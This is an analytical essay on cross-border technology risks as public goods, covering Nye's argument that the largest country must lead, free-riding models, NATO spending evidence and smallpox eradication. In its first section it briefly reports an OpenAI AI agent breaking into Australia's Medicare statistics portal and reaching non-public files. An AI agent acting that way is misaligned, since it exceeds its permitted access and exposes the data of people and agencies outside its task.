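# Transnational technology risks as public goods: free-riding, leadership and joint safeguards

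## Shared technological risks and the argument that the largest country must lead

A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory, a computer virus, a faulty AI system or a radiation leak can harm countries that had no part in the accident. Measures that make such accidents rarer also protect countries that did not pay for them, which raises the question of who will pay. The American political scientist Joseph Nye answered that the largest country must lead. In *COVID-19's Painful Lesson About Strategy and Power*, written in the opening weeks of the pandemic, Nye (2020) described a "classic problem" with public goods, which are goods such as clean air that everyone can share and nobody can be shut out of. If the largest consumer of such a good fails to lead, he argued, the others will free-ride and "the public goods will not be produced".

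Nye quoted Richard Danzig, a former US secretary of the navy, to show that the problem extends to technology. Danzig's *Technology Roulette* (2018), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, lists four things that other countries might release by accident ("Pathogens, AI systems, computer viruses, and radiation") and the remedies ("Agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans, norms, and treaties"). A reporting system commits countries to tell one another about an outbreak or an accident. A shared control is a precaution that several countries apply, such as a containment standard for laboratories. A contingency plan settles in advance who does what in an emergency. Each is a joint safeguard, a measure that lowers a risk for many countries at once.

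Danzig and Nye made different arguments, though. Danzig was addressing the American military, which he thought too ready to equate superiority with security, and he wanted the United States to help even its opponents keep control of their technology. The summary of his report contains nothing about free-riders or the largest country having to go first. His passage supports the premise that the risks are shared, but Nye added the economic argument, which needs separate support.

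The premise that technological risks are shared looks sound. In June 2026 an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) belonging to the American company OpenAI broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached both public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Tighter containment in the United States would have protected an Australian agency that contributed nothing towards it.

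### What is public about a safeguard

Economists call a good public if it is non-rival and non-excludable. A good is non-rival if one person's use of it takes nothing away from anyone else's, a criterion Paul Samuelson introduced in 1954. It is non-excludable if nobody can keep non-payers from enjoying it, a criterion Richard Musgrave added in 1959. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* gives the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one outside his house, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting, and her walking home under it leaves him no less light.

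Goods that fail one or both tests have their own names. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) sorts international goods in the same way, and the second example in each cell below comes from that paper.

| | Someone can keep non-payers out | Nobody can keep non-payers out |
|---|---|---|
| **Use leaves less for others** | Private good: food; a cross-border oil reserve | Common resource: fish in a lake; Antarctic resources |
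| **Use leaves as much for others** | Club good: a film in a cinema; a satellite network | Public good: a streetlight; the eradication of a disease |

WannaCry, a piece of ransomware (software that locks a computer and demands money to unlock it), is a technological example. It struck on 12 May 2017 and hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017), the British public auditor's inquiry into the damage to the National Health Service. That evening a security researcher activated a kill switch by registering a web address that nobody owned. The program tried to contact this address before locking a machine, and stopped if it got an answer. DW's *Spread of global cyberattack curbed* (2017) reported that the kill switch was discovered by accident and did nothing for machines WannaCry had already crippled.

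The kill switch passes both tests of a public good. Protecting a hospital in England did not reduce the protection available to a factory in France, and the researcher had no practical way to charge the world's computer owners and cut off those who refused to pay.

A patched computer is a private good, because installing the fix takes somebody's time and protects the machine that gets it. Other machines stay vulnerable, although they have one fewer machine to catch the infection from. Think Digital Partners (2017) reported the audit's findings that the infected health organisations were all running unpatched or no longer supported Windows systems, and that fairly simple action would have protected them.

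The same distinction applies to vaccines. Peacock (2022), in *Vaccine nationalism will persist*, counts the eradication of smallpox as a global public good, since all of humanity gained from it regardless of country. Vaccine doses are different because sellers and governments can make them rival and excludable. In March 2021, for example, Italy and the European Union blocked 250,000 COVID-19 doses from leaving a factory in Rome for Australia. Within a single country, the usual example of a public good is herd immunity, which Savić (2025), in *Why Public Health Is Not About Public Goods*, describes as equally available to everyone once a population achieves it, including unvaccinated people.

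A vaccine dose is a private good, but it can also help people who don't receive it. *Multi-country collaboration in responding to global infectious disease threats* gives the example of vaccination in one country preventing a variant that would have caused disease in another. Economists call this kind of effect on people outside a transaction an externality. Enough private doses, or private software patches, can add up to public protection, and I suspect that is why private and public goods are so easy to confuse.

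Knowledge falls somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the idea of a steam engine is a public good, while each actual engine is a private one. But patents or secrecy can keep outsiders from using an idea, which makes it work like a club good. Technology can also make it easier to exclude people. Anyone with a receiver could listen to analogue radio, but digital broadcasters can lock out listeners who do not pay.

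The same could happen to parts of Danzig's list. Members of a reporting system could keep its warnings to themselves, and a company could license its safety tools only to allies. But they could hardly stop others from benefiting from the lower chance of a pandemic or a runaway computer virus. The reduction in risk is the public part of a joint safeguard, while the systems and tools that produce it may be partly private or open only to members.

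### Free-riding, and what changes when one party is large

Free-riding means benefiting from a safeguard while paying less than one would under an agreement that served everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Bob and Sally, who each value a radio station at 100. The station costs 150, so if they split the cost, each gains 25. But Bob does better by not paying, whatever Sally does. If she pays, he gains 100 instead of 25, and if she doesn't, he gets nothing instead of losing 50. Sally faces the same choice, so neither pays and the station never goes on air, although both would have preferred to split the cost.

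Now suppose the station is worth 200 to Sally and still 100 to Bob. She can pay the whole 150 and come out 50 ahead, so it makes sense for her to build it even if Bob contributes nothing. The economist Mancur Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member has enough reason to supply the good whatever the others do. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that great powers might supply AI safety on this basis, for example by enforcing standards that mainly serve their own interests.

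Sally's case is a small example of Nye's argument, and it shows that some of the wording in the 2020 version is loose. Bob can free-ride only if Sally pays, because without her there is no station. The earlier article *The American national interest and global public goods* (Nye, 2002) has the order right: leadership by the largest country often lets others free-ride, but without it "the collective bus does not move at all".

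"Largest consumer" is also an odd phrase, because everyone consumes the whole of a non-rival good, so no country consumes more of a smallpox-free world than another. Countries differ in how much they gain from an improvement (their stake) and in how much they can afford. The 2002 article's phrase, "largest beneficiary", is closer, but it covers only the motive, and Sally also needs the 150. In this argument, the largest country is the one with the biggest stake in a safeguard and the most means to supply it. For the hazards on Danzig's list, that is usually the United States.

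Nye's conclusion also became firmer over the years. In 2002 he thought the smaller beneficiaries "unlikely" to manage by themselves, because large numbers of them are difficult to organise. In *The Kindleberger Trap*, named after the economist Charles Kindleberger's account of the 1930s, Nye (2017) says that global public goods are "under-produced" when the largest powers do not lead. By 2020 he was writing that they "will not be produced", and he repeated that wording in Harvard ALI Social Impact Review's *COVID’s New Leadership Challenge*.

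The 2017 version is easier to defend because too little protection is a more plausible prediction than none. Most safeguards, unlike Bob and Sally's station, can be provided in part. For example, a country that pays for a few laboratories in a disease surveillance network still gets some benefit from them.

Countries and companies can also do too little for reasons other than free-riding. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a market failure in which AI companies have weak incentives to prevent harm to third parties. It also describes a trade-off for states between safety measures and domestic AI capabilities, which becomes sharper when a country believes that others are not adopting comparable measures. A government in that position may hold back on safety because it fears falling behind, and a generous contribution from another country would not necessarily reassure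 it.

### Three meanings of "unilateral"

In his 2020 essay, Nye criticized President Donald Trump's "America First" policy and wrote that tariffs and border walls could not solve such problems. Critics tend to call such a policy unilateral, but the word covers at least three courses of action, which affect safeguards differently.

A country can leave a joint effort or contribute less to it. Nye's example was the Trump administration's proposal to halve the American contribution to the World Health Organization's budget. Unless others make up the difference, the safeguard gets weaker for everyone, including the country that cut back.

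A country can also look after itself, by protecting only its own population or by seeking superiority over its rivals. This sometimes works. Britain signed deals with seven manufacturers for more than 400 million COVID-19 vaccine doses. Peacock, who is critical of vaccine nationalism, concedes that the policy arguably served the country well. CORE Econ's textbook chapter *Market successes and failures* describes polio as a public bad until a vaccine let people protect themselves. But self-protection does little to reduce the danger at its source, and when the means of protection are rival, as doses are in a shortage, one country's purchases can leave others more exposed.

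The remaining option is for the largest country to lead alone and ask for nothing in return. Britain, the dominant naval power of the nineteenth century, suppressed piracy, and most countries benefited. Nye accepted in 2002 that unilateral action can partly supply some of the classic public goods. His later proposal that the United States reserve for poor countries 20 percent of the vaccines it produced would have been a similar step.

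A country that leaves joint efforts or protects only itself reduces the common effort, or at best adds little to it. A country that leads alone adds to it directly, though the total rises less if others give less in response. The term "unilateral strategy" is clearer if it covers only leaving joint efforts, protecting only oneself and pursuing superiority, and if leading alone is treated as a form of leadership.

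The largest country can only partly implement Danzig's safeguards by itself. Its navy can chase pirates without other countries' agreement, but a treaty needs other parties and a reporting system needs other countries to report. The leader therefore also has to organise other countries' contributions, and perhaps pay for them. Blomquist and colleagues warn that when great powers each make their own decisions about AI, their choices may feed a race and undo some of the good that any one of them does.

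### What would have to be true

Nye's conclusion depends on four claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

1. Joint safeguards are public goods.
2. Small countries will not pay for them unprompted.
3. The largest country's contribution changes the outcome.
4. No other country or group can take its place.

No country can be excluded from the benefits of reduced risk, but countries can sometimes be excluded from the means of reducing it, such as warnings and tools. Nye himself wrote in 2002 that pure public goods are rare. Where members can make access to these means conditional on a contribution, free-riding becomes less attractive.

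Nye argued in 2017 that free-riding is rational for a small country because its contribution makes so little difference to what it receives. This is persuasive for payments into a common fund but less so for accidents, because one careless laboratory in a small country can greatly affect safety both there and abroad. Cost also matters. The WannaCry researcher provided protection worldwide without any government leading the effort, because registering a web address costs almost nothing.

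The third claim is about total funding, which cannot be judged from the largest country's payment alone. If the United States gives an extra 100 million dollars and other countries cut their payments by the same amount, total funding for the safeguard stays the same. Researchers can also test the claim when the largest country withdraws, by checking whether others make up the loss, but they need to see what the others did afterwards and have some idea of what they would have done anyway.

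The fourth is the most demanding, and Nye's writing leaves room for doubt about it. The 2017 essay describes "coalitions led by the largest powers" providing global public goods, and it notes that China had become the second-largest funder of UN peacekeeping forces. The radio station example shows how a group might manage without a dominant member. If a third neighbour also values the station at 100, any two of the three can split the cost of 150 and each gain 25, even if the third pays nothing. They would still have to agree on which two pay, since the one who doesn't gains 100.

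## Why countries pay too little for a shared safeguard

Unlike Bob and Sally's radio station, most safeguards can be provided in part, so countries have to decide whether to pay and how much. A country that decides alone will usually pay too little.

### Where to stop

How much of a good to buy depends on its marginal benefit, which is what one more unit is worth, and its marginal cost, which is what that unit costs. Someone buying bread should stop when another loaf is worth less to them than its price. With a non-rival good, such as a disease laboratory's warnings, everyone else's benefit counts too. Samuelson's condition for a public good is therefore to keep paying until the sum of everyone's marginal benefits equals the marginal cost.

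Suppose another laboratory costs 10 million dollars a year and is worth 2 million to each of twenty countries. Together they would gain 40 million, so they should build it. But no country acting alone would pay 10 million for something worth 2 million to it.

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, put the difference into two formulas. With MB for a country's marginal benefit and MC for the marginal cost, countries that each pay for their own contributions stop at

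MB₁ = MB₂ = … = MBₙ = MC

but the best total for the group satisfies

MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

When a country decides on its own how much to contribute to a shared safeguard, it ignores the benefit that each extra unit of the safeguard brings to other countries. This ignored benefit grows with the number of countries.

Countries could in principle agree to pay in proportion to what they gain, but nobody can observe those gains directly. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people have a reason to understate how much they value a public good if what they pay depends on the value they report.

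### One large country and twelve small ones

Suppose thirteen countries pay into a fund for a warning network of laboratories. Country i pays g_i, and the payments add up to G. Each country gains b_i × ln G, where b_i is its stake in the network. The natural logarithm, ln, rises steeply at first and then more slowly, so the early laboratories are worth much more than the later ones. One large country has a stake of 40 and the twelve small ones have 5 each, for a total of 100.

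One more unit in the fund costs 1 and is worth b_i/G to country i and 100/G to the whole group. By Samuelson's condition, the total G is best when the group's benefit from one more unit equals its cost, which happens at G = 100.

Acting separately, a country is willing to pay only until b_i/G, the value to it of another unit, falls to 1. It therefore wants G to equal its own stake, b_i. The large country wants a total of 40 and pays all of it. A small country would pay up to 5 if the fund were empty, but at a total of 40 another unit is worth only 5/40, or 0.125, to it, so the small countries pay nothing. The large country also stops at 40, although the next unit would be worth about 2.5 to the thirteen countries together.

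If the large country stops paying, the small ones bring the total up to 5. That is 5 between them, or about 0.42 each if they split it evenly. (They would go on to 60 if they acted as one, but they would need an agreement to do that.)

We can measure free-riding by comparing what each small country pays with what it would pay under an agreement that benefits everyone. In one such agreement, each small country pays 4 and the large one pays 52, which reaches the best total of 100. After payments, each small country gains 19.0, compared with 18.4 when the large country pays for everything, and the large country gains 132 instead of 108. By this measure, each small country underpays by 4 while the large country leads and by about 3.6 after it leaves.

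The departure cuts the supply of the safeguard by seven-eighths, from 40 to 5. The small countries were already free-riding and do so about as much as before, but now the large country free-rides too, since it still benefits from the little they provide.

To get a deal, the large country has to pay a larger share of the cost than it receives of the benefits. Splitting the cost in proportion to stakes would seem fairer, with the large country paying 40 and each small one 5, but each small country would then end up with 18.0, slightly less than the 18.4 it gets by letting the large country pay alone.

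Leaving is also a bad choice for the large country in this example, because its net gain falls from 108 to 64. A government that leaves anyway may think its stake is smaller than 40, expect others to fill the gap, or have political reasons that the calculation doesn't include.

### When each country's costs rise

Now suppose the countries inspect their own laboratories instead of paying into a fund. G is the total number of inspections, and each one lowers the common risk by the same amount, so country i gains b_i × G. Inspections get harder as a country does more of them, so g_i inspections cost g_i²/2 and the next one costs roughly g_i.

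Each country adds inspections until the next one costs as much as it is worth to that country, which happens when g_i equals b_i. The large country carries out 40 and the small ones 5 each, for a total of 100. If the large country stops, the total falls to 60. The small countries still carry out 5 each, because another inspection is always worth 5 to a small country, however many other countries carry out.

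But another inspection is worth 100 to the whole group, so each of the thirteen countries should continue until its next inspection costs 100. The best total is then 1,300.

| | Warning fund | Laboratory inspections |
|---|---|---|
| Gain to a country with stake b | b × ln G | b × G |
| Cost of contributing g | g | g²/2 |
| Best total | 100 | 1,300 |
| Total when countries act separately | 40 | 100 |
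| Amount the large country supplies | 40 | 40 |
| Total if the large country stops | 5 | 60 |

The fund and the inspections are measured in different units, so only the proportions are comparable. The fund reaches 40 percent of its best total and loses almost everything when the large country leaves. The inspections reach less than 8 percent of their best total but lose only 40 percent of their current level when the large country leaves. A safeguard can be badly under-supplied without depending heavily on the largest country, and under-supply alone does not show that this country is indispensable.

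Neither example supports Nye's 2020 wording, that without the largest country the goods "will not be produced", but a small change to the fund example does. If each country's gain is b_i × ln(1 + G), the marginal value of the first unit starts at b_i instead of being almost unlimited. If each small country's stake, b_i, is only 0.9, none of them will pay 1 for the first unit, although it would be worth more than 7 to the twelve together. Without the large country, the total is then zero. The 2020 wording therefore fits safeguards whose first step costs more than it is worth to any small country. Where small countries can take low-cost first steps, the argument supports at most Nye's 2017 wording, "under-produced".

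Real safeguards probably contain some of each. A vaccine research fund looks more like the warning fund, since a dollar from Denmark buys as much as a dollar from the United States. Software patches and laboratory precautions look more like the inspections, because every country has some cheap improvements to make at home. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed the same thing about armies. Each additional soldier costs more as a country calls up more of its population, so a small country can buy a fair amount of conventional strength with the first few percent of its income. Small allies therefore spend more than they would if the price were constant. Both examples also assume that contributions simply add up, which is not true of every safeguard.

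### Large members and large groups

Olson had set out the general theory a year earlier, in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a very large group, each member gets such a small share of the benefit that usually nobody pays voluntarily, which is why states rely on taxes rather than donations. Small groups do better, because some members may gain enough to pay for part of the good themselves. But the members who gain most then pay more than their share of the cost, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

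In the warning fund, the large country has 40 percent of the stakes and pays 100 percent of the cost. "Exploitation" is a strong word for this, because the small countries do not force the large one to pay, and it is exactly as well off as it would be if they didn't exist. Nye accepted the imbalance in 2002, when he wrote that the largest beneficiary should direct "disproportionate resources" towards a public good.

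Olson and Zeckhauser gave two reasons why the large country doesn't threaten to stop contributing unless the others pay. It values the good most, so it would lose more than any small country if it carried out the threat. And even if the threat worked, it could win only a small contribution from each small country. In the warning fund, the large country would lose 43 by stopping, and each small country would pay less than 5 to reach the best total.

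In these examples, a country with a stake of 40 pays 40 whether it is rich or poor. *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) presents a more general model in which people divide their income between private spending and contributions to a public good. Under very weak assumptions, the model has exactly one equilibrium, a set of contributions in which nobody wants to change their own given what the others contribute.

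In one example, two rich countries have incomes of 50 and 40, and twelve poorer ones have 25 each. Each country's well-being is the money it keeps multiplied by the total that all countries spend on the safeguard, so each is willing to pay until the amount it keeps is no larger than that total. The richest country pays 20 and the second pays 10, so the total is 30 and both keep 30. The poorer countries have less than 30 to begin with, so they pay nothing.

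*Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of the research that followed, shows that when tastes are identical there is always an income threshold like this one. Everybody above it contributes, and all contributors end up equally well off.

Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved that small redistributions of money among contributors don't change the total they pay. If the richest country gives 5 to the second, for example, both have 45 and both pay 15, so the total is still 30. Larger redistributions can change who contributes, and then the total changes too.

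Transfers from non-contributors, by contrast, can benefit everyone, a result that Faias and colleagues credit to Cornes and Sandler. Suppose each of the twelve poorer countries gives 1 to the richest country. That country's income rises to 62, and total spending on the safeguard rises to 34. The rich countries are better off, and so are the poorer ones, since 24 × 34 is more than 25 × 30. But the poorer countries have to act together, because one that gave its 1 alone would be worse off.

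How much a leader matters depends partly on the other countries. In this example, if the richest country stops paying, the second raises its contribution from 10 to about 15.7 and each of the poorer ones starts paying about 0.7, so the total falls only from 30 to about 24.3. The loss is milder than in the warning fund, where the next-largest stake was an eighth of the largest. Here the second country is nearly as rich as the first, and the others are just below the threshold.

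### Testing the theory on NATO

Most of the evidence on whether countries pay too little for a shared safeguard comes from military alliances. Olson and Zeckhauser treated NATO's deterrence of an attack as a public good for its members. If they were right, the larger members should have spent a larger percentage of their income on defence.

They ranked fourteen NATO members by gross national product in 1964 and by the percentage of it that went to defence. The United States came first in both rankings, spending 9.0 percent, and Luxembourg came last in both, spending 1.7 percent. The rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and about 0 if they are unrelated, was 0.49. This was statistically significant, but there were large exceptions. Portugal ranked thirteenth in gross national product but second in the share spent on defence, at 7.7 percent. It was fighting an independence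 movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO's purposes.

The theory also fit the data fairly well outside defence. Among 97 members of the United Nations in 1961, the larger economies came closer to paying their assessed contributions in full, with a correlation of 0.40. The results for foreign aid were mixed. The correlation was 0.77 in data for 1960 but 0.44 in a different set for 1962, which was not quite significant with only twelve countries.

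One of their tests compared two kinds of spending within NATO. Each member paid the full cost of its own forces, but members split the cost of common depots and pipelines by negotiated percentages. A member with a 5 percent share could get a pipeline for a twentieth of its price. In the warning fund, the same rule would lead every country to want the best total. A small country that pays 5 percent of each unit wants to stop when 5/G equals 0.05, and a large country that pays 40 percent wants to stop when 40/G equals 0.4, so both want a total of 100.

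For these shared facilities, the imbalance was reversed. The correlation between a member's national income and the percentage of it that went to common infrastructure was −0.54, so smaller members tended to pay relatively more. This is better evidence than the original correlation because it compares the same members in the same alliance under a different payment rule. But it doesn't isolate the effect of that rule, because small members had other reasons to pay. The facilities were in continental Europe, they eventually became the property of the host countries, and building them brought in foreign currency.

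A more serious problem with the correlation for military spending is that large countries may spend more because they have more interests to defend. Plümper and Neumayer's *Free-Riding in Alliances* compares the United States, with troops in 150 countries and roughly 80 percent of the world's aircraft carriers, with Denmark, which had no comparable interests outside its region. Even without NATO, the United States would probably have spent a larger share of its income on defence than Denmark. Studying countries without allies is one way to check this, but Oneal and Whatley (1996) noted in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88* that researchers had rarely done so.

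The correlation also weakened over time, falling from 0.32 in 1960 to 0.10 in 1975 and losing significance after 1967, according to a 1980 study by Sandler and Forbes. (Olson and Zeckhauser had calculated 0.64 for 1960 from other data, which suggests that the result is sensitive to the choice of data with so few countries.) Sandler and Forbes attributed the fall to NATO's move in 1967 from threatening all-out nuclear retaliation to a "flexible response" that relied more on conventional forces. A nuclear deterrent can cover every ally at once, but troops defending one border can't defend another at the same time, so each ally had more reason to pay for its own protection.

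In 1994, Oneal and Diehl still found an effect of size after accounting for several other influences. The effect was about a quarter as strong after 1967 as before, but it remained statistically significant.

Plümper and Neumayer tried to get around the problem of different global interests by studying growth in military spending from 1956 to 1988. For each smaller ally, they estimated how strongly its spending responded to growth in American spending, and to growth in Soviet spending in years when that was faster. They counted an ally as a free-rider if the two responses added up to less than 1.

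By this measure, all but one of the smaller allies were free-riders, but the smallest did not free-ride more than the middle-sized ones. Geography mattered more than size. After setting aside Portugal as an outlier, Plümper and Neumayer found less free-riding among allies next to the Warsaw Pact and more among those whose capitals were far from Moscow. This fits quite well with a theory based on stakes, since an ally near the front has more to lose, but less well with a theory in which size alone decides who pays. Plümper and Neumayer acknowledge that their method would not count an ally as a free-rider if it started with very low spending and then kept pace with the United States.

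Evidence from other alliances is less favourable to the free-riding theory. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, examined 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little sign that members with a small share of the group's GDP were free-riding. *What Do We Know about Alliances and Military Spending?*, published by E-International Relations, reports that earlier studies disagree on whether alliances are associated with higher defence spending, lower spending or no difference, and argues that the result depends on how the allies bargain.

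None of this supports the extreme outcome of the warning fund, in which the small countries pay nothing. NATO's smaller members together supplied about 32 percent of its military spending between 1955 and 1988, according to Plümper and Neumayer, although none supplied more than 7.4 percent. The United States led throughout those years, so we cannot infer from these figures how much the others would have spent without it.

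An army serves the country that pays for it as well as that country's allies. Olson and Zeckhauser concluded that such private benefits reduce under-supply, and that an alliance whose members distrust one another might even have larger forces as a result. Many technological safeguards also have private benefits. For example, a country that tightens containment in its laboratories first protects the people who live near them. Small countries therefore have reasons to pay for such measures whether or not anyone leads, but less reason to pay for a warning network that mostly benefits others.

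## Safeguards that depend on the total, the weakest or the best effort

The warning fund and the laboratory inspections depended on the total contributed, but many safeguards don't. Better locks on one country's virus samples do not make up for missing locks on another's. A rocket that can deflect an asteroid protects everybody even if only one country builds it.

### Sum, minimum and maximum

Economists had traditionally assumed the sum. The American economist Jack Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set two other rules beside it. If xᵢ is what country i contributes and X is the protection that everyone gets, the three are:

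- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- Best effort, which Hirshleifer called "best shot": X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)

In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian explains the difference with a walled city. If safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to it. If attackers can climb over the lowest point, only the height of that point matters. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

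The thirteen countries from the warning fund have the same gains and costs here, and the same stakes of 40 and 5. Under the best-effort rule, the large country still supplies 40 and the small ones supply nothing. If the large country leaves, one small country supplies 5 and the other eleven free-ride on it.

The best-effort rule matters more when two countries have similar stakes. Suppose a second country has a stake of 30 and has already supplied 30. In the fund, the large country would add another 10. Under the best-effort rule, it would have to pay for the full 40 itself to get an improvement it values at about 11.5, so it does nothing. Each country therefore has a reason to wait and see whether the other will pay.

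Under the weakest-link rule, the large country can do very little by itself. No small country wants to go above 5, and anything the large country supplies beyond that is wasted, so it stops at 5 too. A country gains little from free-riding, because doing less lowers its own protection along with everyone else's. But 5 is still too low. Raising protection by one unit now takes an extra unit from each of the thirteen countries, which costs 13 and is worth 100/X to the group, so the best level is 100/13, or about 7.7.

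The large country can raise every country's contribution from 5 to 7.7 by paying the others. The increase costs a small country about 2.7 and is worth about 2.2 to it, so a payment of slightly more than 0.5 is enough to persuade it. Twelve such payments, plus the large country's own increase, come to about 9.2, and the large country gains about 17.2. But the large country is no more indispensable than the rest, since protection falls to zero if any of the thirteen contributes nothing.

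Varian shows that under the weakest-link rule, identical parties can reach the best level by themselves, however many there are. Problems arise when the parties differ, because a larger group is more likely to include a member for whom safety is expensive. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested all three rules in experiments and confirmed the theory's prediction that people free-ride least under the weakest-link rule and most under the best-effort rule.

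The economist Scott Barrett added two categories, mutual restraint and coordination, in *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Mutual restraint covers safeguards that depend on countries not doing something, such as testing nuclear weapons. Coordination covers those that depend on countries doing the same thing, such as following one standard for oil tankers. The examples below are Barrett's, as reproduced by AI Impacts (2016), a research project on the future of AI.

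| Rule | Example | What the largest country can do alone | What it can do by paying others | Who free-rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | Limiting climate change | Supply as much as its own stake justifies | Buy extra effort where it is cheapest | Countries with smaller stakes |
| Weakest link | Eradicating a disease | Almost nothing beyond the lowest level elsewhere | Raise the lowest level | Hardly anyone, except sometimes the last country to act |
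| Best effort | Deflecting an asteroid | Supply the whole safeguard | Little, unless another country can do the job more cheaply | Everyone except the supplier |
| Mutual restraint | Not testing nuclear weapons | Remove its own part of the danger | Compensate countries that give up an advantage | A country that goes ahead while others hold back |
| Coordination | A standard for oil tankers | Pick a standard that others have reason to follow | Help poorer countries to adopt it | Nobody |

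Barrett saw no need for countries to share costs when the safeguard is mutual restraint or a common standard. But mutual restraint is difficult to enforce, and a common standard works only once enough countries have adopted it.

### Asteroid defence and smallpox eradication

Asteroid defence is the most favourable case for a single leader. AI Impacts expected the world to get it, because it is likely to be worthwhile and affordable for at least one country. The other countries would free-ride, but this would not weaken the defence. Barrett still saw a use for cooperation, because countries might argue about who should pay and what exactly to do.

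Smallpox eradication, by contrast, required success everywhere. An infectious disease dies out in a country once enough people are immune. If one infected person would infect R₀ others in a population without any immunity, the necessary share is 1 − 1/R₀. Polio has an R₀ of about 6, for example, so about five people in six need to be immune. Barrett, in *Global Disease Eradication*, writes the condition for the whole world as

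min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ 1 − 1/R₀

where pᵢ is the immunised share of country i's population. A country that falls short can reinfect the others. Botswana eliminated smallpox, for instance, and then got it back from South Africa.

In 1960, a World Health Organization (WHO) conference urged all affected countries to run their smallpox campaigns at the same time. Brazil and many African countries declined to start, according to *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a paper on what malaria campaigns can learn from smallpox. Dedicated funding from 1967 helped the WHO persuade countries to expand their programmes, even when the sums were small.

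Barrett estimates in *Eradication versus control* that the campaign used about 100 million dollars of international money over roughly ten years and saved the world about 1.35 billion dollars a year. At a 3 percent discount rate, a permanent saving is worth about 33 times its yearly amount, so the benefits were about 450 times the cost.

That ratio leaves out what poor countries spent, which was about two-thirds of the cost of eliminating the disease there. A total cost of around 300 million dollars would bring the ratio down to 150. That total is consistent with the 23 million a year for 1967–79 given in a case study by the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank. Barrett's *Global Disease Eradication* gives a ratio of about 90. Even the lowest of these ratios is very high for a public investment.

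The United States alone saved about 150 million dollars a year by no longer vaccinating, a total benefit of about 5 billion dollars. The group was privileged in Olson's sense, because the United States could have paid all the international costs itself and received 50 times as much in return.

Yet the campaign nearly failed for lack of support. WHO members approved a first budget of just 50,000 dollars per country by a margin of two votes, and in the first seven years donors gave a total of less than 200,000 dollars a year in cash. The United States contributed more than any other country, but Sweden and others had to fill the gap. Barrett suggests that the United States may have held back because it hoped others would pay, or felt that they should, and because the benefits were spread so widely among Americans that nobody had much reason to lobby for them.

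The campaign also had more than one leader. *Re-assessing the Foundations* (Bhattacharya and Campani, 2020) describes how the Soviet Union proposed the programme that the World Health Assembly announced in 1958. The United States pledged more money and technical help in 1965, and *Rethinking malaria* attributes the campaign's success partly to strong backing from both superpowers. This only partly supports Nye's argument. Support from the largest countries mattered, but the United States did not pay for everything, even though its stake was big enough to justify doing so.

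India had already tried and failed to eliminate smallpox on its own, though it stood to gain about as much as the United States, for an extra cost of only about 17 million dollars. Barrett attributes the failure to a lack of technical and managerial expertise. Helping the weakest participant may therefore mean sending skilled managers and technical experts as well as money.

### Eleven laboratories

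Eradication is all or nothing, but helping the weakest participant can be worthwhile even when some risk remains. Suppose ten laboratories each have a 0.1 percent chance per year of releasing a dangerous pathogen, and an eleventh has a 5 percent chance. If the accidents are independent, the chance of at least one release is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰ × (1 − 0.05) ≈ 5.95%

| Change | Chance of at least one release per year |
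|---|---|
| None | 5.95% |
| Halve the risk at each of the ten | 5.47% |
| Remove all risk at the ten | 5.00% |
| Cut the risk at the eleventh to 1% | 1.99% |

Suppose the ten safer laboratories belong to a rich country and the eleventh to a poor one, and a release from any of them would cost the rich country 10 billion dollars. Halving the risk in its own laboratories is worth about 47 million dollars a year to the rich country, while cutting the risk at the foreign laboratory to 1 percent is worth about 396 million. The rich country could sensibly pay for the foreign laboratory's filters and training even if it cared nothing about the people who live nearby.

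Every laboratory's risk counts here, so this is not strictly a weakest-link safeguard. When risks are small, the joint risk is close to their sum, which is 6 percent in this case, and removing a percentage point does nearly as much good at one laboratory as at another. The eleventh laboratory should get the money because it has far more risk to remove and has probably not yet taken some cheap precautions.

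Theft comes closer to the pure weakest-link rule. If eleven laboratories hold the same virus, a thief can choose the one with the worst security, and better locks at the other ten won't help. Someone ordering dangerous DNA can likewise try another supplier after a refusal.

Paying for the weakest countries may lead a government that expects foreign help to put off spending its own money. This did not ruin the smallpox campaign, in which the affected countries still paid most of the cost, but it is a reason to offer help in return for a contribution from the recipient.

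### When each country will act if the others do

Bob and Sally's radio station was a prisoner's dilemma, because each of them did better by not paying whatever the other did. A weakest-link safeguard can instead be a problem of assurance, in which each country will act if it is sure that the others will. The classic example is Rousseau's stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, but each can catch rabbits alone. Crawford (1997), in *Learning Dynamics, Lock-In, and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Coordination Games*, gives a hunter these payoffs:

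| | All the others hunt the stag | At least one other hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt the stag | 2 | 0 |
| Hunt rabbits | 1 | 1 |

No hunter gains by switching alone, whether the others are hunting the stag or rabbits. Both situations can therefore last, although all the hunters prefer hunting the stag together.

A hunter should join if the chance that all the others will join is more than 50 percent. With one partner, that partner must be more than 50 percent likely to join. With fourteen others who decide independently, each must be more than 95 percent likely to join. Assurance is therefore much harder to get in a large group, even if its members are just as trustworthy.

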